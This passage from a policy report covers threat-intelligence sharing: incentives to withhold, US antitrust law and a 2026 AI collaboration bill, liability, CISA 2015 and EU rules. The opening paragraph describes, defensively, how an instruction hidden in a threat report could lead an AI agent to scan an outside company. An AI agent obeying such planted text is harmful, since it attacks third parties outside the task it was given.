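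The report may also change which attacker the hospital imitates. If several members describe the same framework, the red team should test with that framework instead of one it built itself. But a single vivid report shouldn't replace the usual tests, because the feeds miss most of what attackers do.

If an AI agent reads incoming reports, an attacker could hide an instruction in one, such as a line telling the agent to scan an outside company, and the agent might obey it. The red team should have a person turn each report into a test plan, and should keep its usual limits on targets.

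The red team must also tell the defenders which traces are its own before anyone shares them. Otherwise an analyst could report the test as a real attack, and the other members of the ISAC would waste time searching for the hospital's own agent.

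## Competition between firms and antitrust law

A hospital may keep quiet about an attack just to save £300 of staff time. A bank has further reasons to keep quiet. Warning another bank might protect a competitor, and its lawyers may advise that talking to competitors is risky under antitrust law, the American name for the rules against restricting competition. People often confuse these two obstacles, but a change in the law can remove only the legal concern. The bank may still not want to help a competitor.

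### Why a firm might stay silent

Suppose two banks each learn something useful about attackers every month. If one bank shares what it learned, it loses 2 units in staff time and embarrassment, and the other avoids 3 units of losses.

| | Bank B shares | Bank B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A shares | A gains 1, B gains 1 | A loses 2, B gains 3 |
| Bank A withholds | A gains 3, B loses 2 | Neither gains |

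Bank A is better off by 2 if it withholds threat intelligence, whatever Bank B does. The same is true for Bank B, so neither shares, although each would have gained 1 if both had.

Competition between the banks can make this worse. If 1 of the 3 that the other bank gains comes from customers it wins from the sharer, the sharer loses 3 in total, including those customers. If both banks shared, each would then gain 3 and lose 3, so neither would benefit overall, although their customers might still be safer.

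Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, showed that firms which share information each spend less on their own security. In a simplified version of their model, two banks each want the protection that 100 units of spending would buy, and half of what one bank's spending achieves can also help the other. If both share, each needs to spend only about 67, because the other bank's spending provides the remaining 33 units of protection. If Bank A stops sharing but Bank B continues, Bank B has to spend the full 100. Bank A still gets half the benefit of that, so it spends only 50. Bank A therefore gains by withholding information even if sharing costs it nothing.

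In this version, sharing saves money but leaves both banks exactly as secure as before. Gordon and colleagues found that security can also rise or fall, depending on how the shared information affects the value of a firm's own spending.

Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result with different assumptions in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005). In their model, customers prefer secure products, and sharing information and spending on security reinforce each other. Sharing is also worth more to firms whose products are close substitutes, even though it helps a rival, because better security lets such firms compete less fiercely on price.

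Both results come from mathematical models, and each probably fits some kinds of information better than others. A finished patch can replace work the recipient would otherwise have done, but a description of how a gang misuses backup accounts makes the recipient's own monitoring more valuable, because its staff now know what to look for. An exchange should be more worried if its members stop testing their own networks, because each one that stops leaves the group with one fewer independent search.

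### Firms that sell or ration protection

Security firms have a stronger reason to withhold threat intelligence, because they sell it. If a firm published everything it learned, its rivals' customers would get the same protection as its own. But customers' fees also pay for the analysts who discover the attackers, so a rule forcing firms to give everything away could leave less intelligence to share.

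AI developers can create a similar inequality when they limit access to their strongest models. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, Representative Seth Magaziner said that some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him they found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities with Mythos. Small banks without access and their customers still had to wait. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) provides the transcript.

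Madhavi Singh argues in the competition-policy site ProMarket that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme, may break antitrust law. Google could secure its browser before competing browser makers had the same opportunity, and the security company CrowdStrike gained an advantage over smaller firms that Anthropic left out. Singh also finds it unclear how Anthropic chose the members. She warns that a court might see the arrangement as a group refusing to deal with outsiders.

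Her legal argument depends on who drew up the list. A company can normally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's position is much stronger if it chose the partners alone than if the partners agreed among themselves to keep rivals out. There is also a good security reason to limit the release, since giving everyone access would include attackers. The small bank also benefits when a partner repairs widely used open-source software, though not when a large bank repairs its own network.

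Governments can also create unequal access. At the same hearing, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, warned that President Trump's June executive order could give the best security tools to companies in good standing with the administration. Published criteria and a fixed end date would make it harder for a developer or government to use early access to reward its friends.

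### Making sharing worthwhile

An exchange can require members to contribute if they want to receive anything. Each bank in the two-bank example would then gain 1 by contributing and nothing by staying out, so it would contribute. The Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members are competing security companies, sets minimum contributions in this way. This rule suits large firms that see attacks every day better than it suits an ISAC with many small members.

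Repeated dealings can have the same effect without a formal rule. Suppose Bank A shares every month until it finds that Bank B has withheld something, and then stops for good. If *d* is the chance that the relationship continues for another month, Bank B can expect a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *d*) from sharing. Withholding gives it 3 once and nothing afterwards. Sharing is therefore at least as good if:

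*1 ÷ (1 − d) ≥ 3, so d ≥ 2/3*

Banks that expect to deal with each other for years easily meet this condition. But withholding is hard to notice, because a bank that shares nothing for a month may not have been attacked. If Bank A notices withholding only a quarter of the time, *d* has to be at least 89%.

A government could also pay the cost of sharing. In the example, each bank would share information worth 3 to the other if it were paid slightly more than 2. But paying for each report would also encourage worthless reports. Funding analysts at an ISAC to write the reports for members is safer, since that lowers the cost of sharing without rewarding volume.

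### What antitrust law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements between firms that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal in themselves, or "per se". If two banks agree on the fee they will charge for a loan, a plaintiff doesn't have to show that customers were worse off, and the banks can't defend themselves by arguing that the fee was fair.

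Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". They compare competition under the agreement with what it would probably have been without it. Exchanges of information usually fall under this rule, but they can still be illegal. For example, two banks that regularly tell each other their planned fees may end up charging the same amount without agreeing to do so.

Lawyers are cautious partly because the government, customers and competitors can all sue, and a successful plaintiff can collect three times its losses. Lawyers are also rarely blamed for forbidding a harmless conversation that might have prevented an attack.

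### US guidance from 2014 to 2026

In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the FTC, tried to reassure firms about sharing cybersecurity information. Their *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information* explains that they would consider why firms were sharing, what they shared and whether it was likely to harm competition. A malicious file's fingerprint or an attacker's network address is technical and reveals nothing about a firm's prices or plans. The agencies concluded that properly designed sharing "should not raise antitrust concerns" unless firms used it as a cover for anticompetitive conduct.

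The statement relied on a case from 2000, in which the Electric Power Research Institute asked the Justice Department to review a plan for energy companies to share security practices and information about vulnerabilities. The plan might later include live information about attacks. Participants would not discuss equipment prices or recommend particular suppliers, and the department had no objection. An ISAC can adopt the same limits. For example, its members can warn each other that a firewall has a flaw, but they should not agree to stop buying from its maker.

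The agencies also issued broader guidelines in 2000 on how they judged collaboration between competitors of any kind. They withdrew these in December 2024 after a 3–2 vote at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to Bloomberg's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024). They considered the guidelines outdated and feared that firms would treat parts of them as legal protection that no statute provided. But a footnote in the Justice Department and FTC's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* keeps the 2014 cybersecurity statement in force. An AI developer that wants to discuss the dangers of its unreleased models therefore has less official reassurance than before, while a bank that shares an attacker's address has the same reassurance it had under the 2014 statement.

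In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new guidelines. The FTC (2026) extended the deadline from 24 April to 21 May, and the agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that in September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about proposed AI safety collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem.

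### The case of model distillation

The best-documented complaint about antitrust law concerns distillation, which means training one AI model on another's outputs. Developers often use it legitimately, for example to make a small, cheap version of their own model. American developers object when a foreign competitor distills their models on a large scale and against their terms of service. The copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and if its makers release the weights, criminals can use it too.

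Successful distillation could give defenders less time to repair flaws before attackers get an equally capable model. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum told the June hearing that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six months. He thinks distillation is part of the reason. That is plausible, but the shrinking lead doesn't prove it, since foreign developers may also have improved their own methods.

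Like other attackers, a distiller can split its work between several companies' models. If the companies compared account details, network addresses and patterns of use, they might recognise that their accounts belonged to the same customer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation.

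But Meserole told the hearing that antitrust law had forced the Forum to be "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation. Its members had not discussed how to counter it. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and said greater clarity about distillation would be especially valuable.

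Working together to counter distillation is legally riskier for companies than working together to detect it. If OpenAI warns Google about a suspicious customer, Google can decide for itself whether to close that customer's account. If they agree that neither will serve the customer, they may be organising a boycott, possibly against a competitor of both. The companies also have a commercial reason to act, because a cheap copy takes away their customers, so a court would have to work out how much of their motive was security.

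The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that measures against distillation should also help against other threats. Her examples were sharing threat intelligence and helping companies watch for misuse of their models. This is a sensible test, because a system that detects one customer using hundreds of false accounts could catch a criminal gang as well as a competitor.

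It is hard to tell how much antitrust law holds companies back. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, employees of leading developers often say in private that their lawyers' fears are a central reason for not collaborating more. But legal risk is also a convenient excuse for a company that would rather not help its rivals. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, antitrust lawyer Miller argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

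### The July 2026 bill

On 23 July 2026, two senators and two representatives, one from each party in each chamber, introduced a bill to remove the legal doubt. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would create an antitrust exemption for work on six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
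- AI substantially helps somebody to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure and is likely to cause significant harm to security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor it, control it or shut it down.
- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
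- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill would protect exchanging information or assistance about these risks, as well as agreeing to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI to reduce them. Before agreeing on a delay, companies would have to send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They would not need approval, and the department would have to keep the notice from the public.

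If someone sued, the companies would have to prove that they had more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The bill's definition of "exclusively" allows an insubstantial part of the action to have another purpose. Suppose two developers postpone releasing their models because of a cyber risk, and an executive's email welcomes the extra months of sales for the old models. The companies would have to show that the extra sales were a minor benefit and at most a small part of the reason for the delay.

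Recipients of shared information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The sharing provision expressly excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. The provision on delays has no such list, although the rule about purpose should exclude most of the same conduct. The attorney general could ask a court to stop any collaboration likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies meant well.

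Google and the health sector's ISAC endorsed the bill, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), a release from Senator Adam Schiff's office. In the release, Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI says that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If the bill passed and companies still shared little, that would be good evidence that competition had been the main obstacle.

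The bill would change little for ordinary threat intelligence. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already exempts sharing it from antitrust law, yet participation in the government's automated sharing programme fell by more than half between 2020 and 2022.

### The lawsuit over a slowdown

The argument about agreed delays reached a court in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development for the sake of safety. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of all such subscribers in the United States.

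In a lawsuit described by Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs argue that the companies agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes a subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that any of the companies may slow down on its own. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation.

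The plaintiffs rely heavily on the companies' public statements. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, while Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks show that the companies knew about the legal risk, but they don't by themselves show an agreement. Four executives can support the same idea without committing their companies to it. Private messages that set a date or a limit on the companies' models would make the plaintiffs' case much stronger.

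### A warning or an agreement

The lawsuit differs from ordinary threat-sharing in whether each company remains free to decide what to do next. The following examples run roughly from least to most risky under current law.

| What two AI developers do | Why the risk is low or high |
|---|---|
| One warns the other about a prompt that defeats its safeguards | The information is technical, and each decides how to respond |
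| One identifies an account that seems to be distilling its model | The same, if they don't discuss prices or other customers |
| One reveals when it plans to release its next model | A rival's future plans can help a company decide to compete less |
| Both agree to refuse the same customer | This may be a boycott |
| Both agree to postpone their next models | This reduces what customers can buy, and a court might treat it as illegal in itself |

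An embargo on a security flaw is hard to place in this list. The roughly 100 vendors that prepared the PHP fix agreed to delay releasing their patches until a set date. But the delay was short, covered only one repair, and gave users a better chance of getting the patch before attackers learned of the flaw. A court would probably judge the agreement by its effects and find little harm to competition. The agreement would be harder to defend if the vendors had also agreed not to release a competing product in the meantime.

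### Guidance or an exemption

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts how the law should treat AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested a business review, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The Chamber doesn't name the experts or give exact numbers, so its summary is better evidence of their arguments than of how many hold each view.

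One expert pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition. Another cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public, and the court rejected this defence. The same reasoning could make it difficult for AI companies to defend an agreed delay on safety grounds.

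FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration thinks the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

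The argument for an exemption is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. Guidance would not have prevented September's lawsuit, because the plaintiffs are private citizens. The Just Security article, whose authors advised the bill's sponsors, adds that a formal review often takes months, by which time a warning about a new model may be useless. Singh replies that the Justice Department can work faster, as it did when medical suppliers wanted to cooperate during the COVID-19 pandemic.

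These arguments support treating the bill's two halves differently. The exemption for sharing information is worth having because warnings are urgent, recipients stay free to compete, and the bill limits how they can use what they learn. An agreement to delay a product can harm every customer, and companies usually have time to seek approval first. Congress could require them to get the Justice Department's approval, with a decision due within a fixed period such as 30 days, instead of just filing a notice that the public never sees. If a delay is important enough for every developer to observe, the government could also order it by law. Companies would then not need to agree among themselves, and the order would apply equally to competitors left out of the discussion.

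## Liability and confidentiality

Sharing threat intelligence carries legal risks beyond competition law. Suppose the first hospital from the earlier example warns its ISAC about Monday's intrusion. If it lists the laboratory's network address by mistake, other hospitals may block the laboratory, which could sue over the lost business. Patients who learn of the intrusion through the warning could sue over their exposed records, and a regulator could open an investigation. If the warning includes employees' names, the hospital may also break privacy law.

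The hospital could also lose legal privilege, which lets a client refuse to give its opponents confidential communications with its lawyers or documents prepared for a lawsuit. Showing this material to outsiders can end that protection.

The warning also shows what the hospital knew and when. If the hospital reports a flaw in March and a gang exploits it on the hospital's own network in June, the patients' lawyers will ask why nobody had fixed it. An internal test report can be used as evidence in the same way, even if the hospital never shares it.

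### Why a firm might prefer not to know

After the 2017 Equifax breach, the FTC alleged that the company's security staff had ordered a patch within 48 hours but never checked that anyone had installed it. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million to settle claims by federal and state authorities. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission sued SolarWinds and quoted employees' internal criticisms of the company's security. A judge dismissed most of that case in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in 2025.

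Cases like these can make ignorance look cheaper than testing. Suppose each flaw in the hospital's systems has a 10% chance of leading to a breach. A breach costs £1 million if the hospital didn't know about the flaw, and £3 million if it knew and had left the flaw open. Without testing, the expected loss is £100,000 per flaw. If the hospital tests, finds every flaw and fixes a share *f* of them in time, the expected loss per flaw is:

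*(1 − f) × 10% × £3 million*

Testing saves a hospital money only if the hospital fixes more than two-thirds of the flaws it finds. A hospital that fixes 90% loses £30,000 per flaw on average. If it fixes only half, it loses £150,000 per flaw, more than if it had never tested, even though its patients are safer because half as many flaws lead to a breach. AI makes this problem worse because it finds flaws faster than most organisations can fix them.

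The law could remove this incentive by keeping test results out of court, so that a breach costs £1 million either way. Alternatively, it could treat a failure to test as negligence, so that a breach costs £3 million either way. The second approach leaves patients with a claim, and it becomes more reasonable as testing gets cheaper. Meanwhile, the hospital can protect itself by recording why it fixed other flaws first and what temporary protection it used. Negligence law generally requires a firm to take reasonable care, not to fix everything at once.

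### What courts have said about security reports

American courts often ask whether a firm would have produced a similar report without the prospect of a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an investigator's report on its data breach. The bank already had a contract with the investigator for similar work, and it had given the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. In 2021 another court ordered the law firm Clark Hill to produce a report that it had shared with its technical staff and the FBI.

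The retailer Target did better in 2015, when a court protected most of its lawyers' material. Target had run two investigations of its breach, an ordinary one and another to help its lawyers.

Under these rulings, a continuous red team's reports will rarely be privileged, because the organisation would write them anyway. It is still better to write a full technical report, on the assumption that a court may read it, and to keep legal advice in a separate document. A lawyer might advise the testers to report by telephone and write little down, which would leave less evidence for a plaintiff but also make it harder for engineers to reproduce and repair the flaws.

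### What the 2015 Act protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces several of these risks for organisations in the United States. It covers two kinds of information, cyber threat indicators and defensive measures. A cyber threat indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat or vulnerability, such as a malicious address, a method of attack or the harm an attack caused. A defensive measure, such as a firewall rule, detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

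According to DHS and the Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024), defensive measures exclude anything that damages other people's systems or gives unauthorised access to them, so a company that broke into strangers' routers to patch them would get no protection. The entire contents of a hacked computer would probably not qualify either, although the indicators extracted from it would.

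The sender must share the information to protect systems or data. It must also remove anything it knows to be personal information, unless it is directly related to the threat. In a report on a phishing email, the hospital can normally keep the address the email came from but should remove the recipients' names. If attackers have taken over an employee's account to send such emails, other organisations may need that employee's address to block them, so the hospital can include it. A sender that knowingly leaves in irrelevant personal information loses the Act's protection for that report.

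The protection also depends on who receives the information.

| Recipient | Protection from lawsuits over the sharing | Protection of privilege and limits on regulators |
|---|---|---|
| Another firm or an ISAC | Yes | No |
| CISA, through automated sharing, a web form or email | Yes | Yes |
| The firm's own federal regulator, about a threat | Yes | Yes |
| Another federal agency, such as the FBI | Only when following up an indicator already sent to CISA or the regulator | Yes |

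If the hospital sends an indicator to the FBI first, it gets no protection from lawsuits over that message, even if the FBI immediately forwards the indicator to CISA. A county-run hospital gets no such protection by any route, because the Act reserves it for private organisations and public utilities.

Private firms that exchange this information also get an antitrust exemption. It covers help with preventing or investigating an attack, but not price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists or competitive plans. The exemption may not cover warnings about distillation, because the Act's definition of a threat excludes actions that only break a consumer service's terms. AI developers could argue that a distiller's accounts are not consumer accounts, or that using false identities goes beyond a breach of terms.

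A court must dismiss a lawsuit over sharing that followed the Act, but patients can still sue over the breach itself. Although they can't obtain the hospital's report from the government under freedom-of-information law, their lawyers can ask the hospital for its own copy. The Act therefore does little to reduce the risk that discourages testing.

### A malicious address and an unfixed flaw

The network address from Monday's intrusion is clearly an indicator, because the hospital saw it controlling a machine. The hospital can send it to the health ISAC with protection from lawsuits and an antitrust exemption. If the ISAC later passes the record to CISA without removing personal data, only the ISAC loses its protection.

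If the address turns out to belong to the laboratory, a court would have to decide whether a harmless address counts as an indicator. The court would probably excuse an honest mistake, since the guidance allows a company to share an address whose traffic "appears to be" probing for a weakness. The hospital should still keep the log that led it to suspect the address.

Suppose the hospital's red team finds an unfixed flaw in its appointment software and wants to tell Gold Eagle, the US government's clearinghouse. The Act covers this information because its definition of an indicator includes vulnerabilities, whether or not anyone has attacked them. It is less clear whether the Act fully covers sharing through Gold Eagle. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advises firms that are unsure to look for protection in the clearinghouse's contract terms or in government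 policy.

A report submitted to CISA through a web form should be protected. A report emailed to the Treasury, which manages Gold Eagle, might not be, unless the Treasury regulates the sender. Under the Act, whose text is in govinfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, the president can authorise another agency, other than the Defense Department or the NSA, to run an additional channel after giving Congress 30 days' notice. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* lists the heads of both excluded agencies among the clearinghouse's members. Their membership doesn't remove the protection for reports sent to CISA, which already has to pass indicators to the Defense Department automatically.

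If the Act does apply, it also restricts those agencies to using the flaw for listed purposes, which include protecting systems, preventing specific threats of death or serious economic harm, and investigating certain crimes. Ordinary foreign spying is not on the list. This is close to the rule that would reassure firms worried about another EternalBlue. However, a broad reading of "specific threats" could weaken it, and outsiders would struggle to detect a violation.

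The hospital should also read its contract with the software's maker before reporting the flaw. The Act overrides conflicting laws but leaves private contracts in force, so a confidentiality clause could still forbid the report.

### Expiry and renewal

Congress wrote the Act to last ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025. According to *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, it lapsed for more than six weeks until Congress revived it through 30 January 2026, then lapsed again for a few days before an extension in early February carried it to the end of September. Another stopgap extended it to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

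The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Senator Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He wants to attach an amendment that would stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, as he says the agency CISA did under President Biden. His objection has little to do with threat intelligence, and the Biden administration denied that the agency's work had infringed on free speech. Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calls Paul "the impediment" in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Peters has sponsored two bills to extend the Act to 2035, one of which would also have protected sharing during the first lapse.

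Thirty-five business groups asked Congress on 1 November to put a ten-year renewal of the Act into the annual defence bill. They argued that faster, AI-driven attacks make the Act's legal certainty more important. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version includes the renewal and the Senate version doesn't.

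On 8 December, the House introduced a bill that would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and would also extend the Act. The Act will expire on 11 December unless Congress passes this or another extension. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House* that Paul is leaving the chair and that Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, is expected to lead the committee next year. Hassan co-sponsored Peters's original ten-year bill, so a long renewal looks more likely in 2027 than it did in 2026.

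### Do firms share because of the Act?

The lapses were a chance to see how much sharing depends on the Act. CNAS quotes a congressional staffer's estimate that expiry would cause "maybe an 80 to 90 percent" reduction in the flow of threat information. But Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance and co-wrote the CNAS article, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or those already sharing from doing more.

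Daniel's observation counts against the staffer's forecast, but it is an imperfect test. The Act was in force for most of the year he described, and during the lapses firms could reasonably expect Congress to revive it. His members are also security companies that already have contracts with one another and a commercial reason to share. A hospital considering joining an ISAC might have reacted differently, and nobody would have known if it had decided not to send reports.

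Most of the first lapse coincided with a government shutdown, so even a sharp fall in sharing would have been hard to interpret. A better test would follow the same ISAC members before, during and after a lapse, and count their reports to one another separately from their reports to the government. It should also check whether members kept sending network addresses but stopped describing how attackers had got in, since those descriptions are more useful than addresses but also more embarrassing to share.

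Sharing doesn't become illegal when the Act lapses. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises in *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* that companies may continue sharing but need to weigh the risks more carefully. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2025) reported that the agency CISA had no near-term plan to end its automated sharing programme even if the Act expired.

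Participation in that programme also fell sharply at one point before the lapses, while the Act was in force, which suggests that legal protection isn't enough by itself. The most plausible reading is that the Act matters more to cautious newcomers and their lawyers than to organisations that already trust each other. That is still a good reason to renew it, because an exchange needs new members to cover more attacks.

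Daniel wants Congress to renew the Act unchanged for a medium term and use that time to update it for AI. CNAS would add explicit protection for warnings about distillation, such as patterns of suspicious queries. A short renewal could be worth more than a ten-year renewal with the old definitions, but only if Congress improves the law before the next deadline.

### The European approach

EU law relies more on reporting duties than on immunity from lawsuits. Under NIS2, a 2022 directive that covers essential services such as hospitals and energy companies, member states must allow organisations to exchange threat intelligence voluntarily. DORA lets financial firms share it within trusted groups if they protect business secrets and personal data and follow competition rules. Both laws require organisations to tell their regulator when they join such a group. Neither gives them the broad protection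 from private lawsuits that the American Act offers.

NIS2 also makes some reporting compulsory. An organisation must send a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. The Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar timetable to manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. They must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Reporting a flaw that nobody is exploiting remains voluntary.

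Compulsory reporting prevents a firm from staying silent to protect its reputation. But a firm that must report within 24 hours knows little at that point, and its lawyers have reason to remove anything the law doesn't require. The reports also give authorities a collection of flaws that may have no patch, and the risk of a leak is the same as at any clearinghouse. The Cyber Resilience Act lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional cases, which reduces that risk but means other countries are warned later.

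Under both of the EU's laws, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act, the mere act of notifying doesn't increase a firm's liability. American law goes further for compulsory reports. Title 6 bars regulators from using a compulsory report made only to CISA to punish the organisation that sent it, unless the regulator accepts such reports as meeting its own reporting requirements.

European data-protection law also limits what firms can send abroad. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that an IP address can be personal data if its holder has a legal way to identify the person behind it. The address of a server rented by an attacker may not identify anyone, but gangs also use hijacked home computers, whose addresses may. A French hospital needs a legal basis to send such an address to an American ISAC, usually an EU decision that the recipient's protections are adequate or standard contract clauses.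 The current EU–US adequacy arrangement covers only organisations that have signed up to it, and many non-profits aren't eligible.

The 2015 Act can't solve this problem because it overrides only American law. The French hospital can avoid most of the problem by first sending a description of the attackers' behaviour, which needs no personal data and stays useful for longer than addresses do. The hospital can then send the addresses under the contract clauses.

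### Candour and negligence

The strongest objection to legal protection is that it lets a careless firm escape the consequences of its failure by reporting it. If a hospital ignored a critical patch for a year and admits this to CISA after a break-in, its patients might reasonably want a regulator to use that admission against it.

American aviation shows how a law can encourage people to report mistakes without excusing all of them. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA. The aviation regulator can't use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes, but it can investigate using other evidence. Pilots who promptly report breaking a rule usually avoid a penalty, but only if the violation was accidental.

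The 2015 Act partly resembles this arrangement, since it protects the shared indicator but leaves firms open to lawsuits over the breach. Its limit on regulators is less clear. Under the guidance, regulators can't use shared information in an enforcement action, but the Act's text mainly protects a firm's "lawful activities", which might not include ignoring a required patch. Congress could settle this by barring regulators from using the report itself while letting them act on evidence they obtain independently.

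Test results need a different rule because the aim is to get the flaws fixed. A safe harbour, a legal rule that protects those who meet its conditions, could keep a red team's report out of court for a limited period, such as 90 days for a serious flaw. The hospital would have to repair or isolate the affected system within that time, or show why it couldn't. After that, patients could use the report as evidence. In the earlier example, this would make testing attractive even to a hospital that fixed only half its flaws at first, as long as it isolated the rest.

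Under a related Ohio rule, in force since 2018, a company that follows a recognised security standard has a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches. However, a standard can become outdated while the company still complies with it. Because attackers' models improve every few months, a defence like this should require recent tests and repairs as well as a written security programme.

### Terms for a sharing agreement

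When the Act has lapsed or doesn't apply, firms must rely mainly on a contract. It can settle what the members owe one another and reduce the chance of giving outsiders a reason to sue, but it can't stop patients, regulators or the laboratory from taking action, because they haven't signed it. A useful agreement would cover the following points.

| Term | What the members agree |
|---|---|
| Purpose | They use the information only to protect systems, never for sales or to embarrass the sender |
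| Content | They follow the Act's definitions, so that its protection applies whenever it is in force |
| Personal data | The sender removes what nobody needs, and a named person at the recipient deletes anything missed |
| Onward sharing | The Traffic Light Protocol labels become binding, with stated rules for telling contractors and governments |
| Legal demands | A member that receives a court order or regulator's request warns the sender first, if the law allows |
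| Mistakes | Senders promise honesty, not accuracy; they correct errors quickly, and members don't sue over honest ones |
| Response | Each member decides for itself what to block or patch, and nobody discusses prices or customers |
| Privilege | Members share technical facts and leave out their lawyers' advice |
| Security | Recipients limit access, delete unfixed flaws when they no longer need them and report any leak within a day |
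| Transfers abroad | Standard clauses cover personal data that leaves the EU |
| Duration | The duties of confidentiality continue after a member leaves or the Act expires |

Each member should also briefly record why it shared a piece of information, as Morrison Foerster advises. Members need to sign the agreement before an attack. In the hospital example, the gang attacked its second target only three days after its first, and negotiating a contract could easily take longer.
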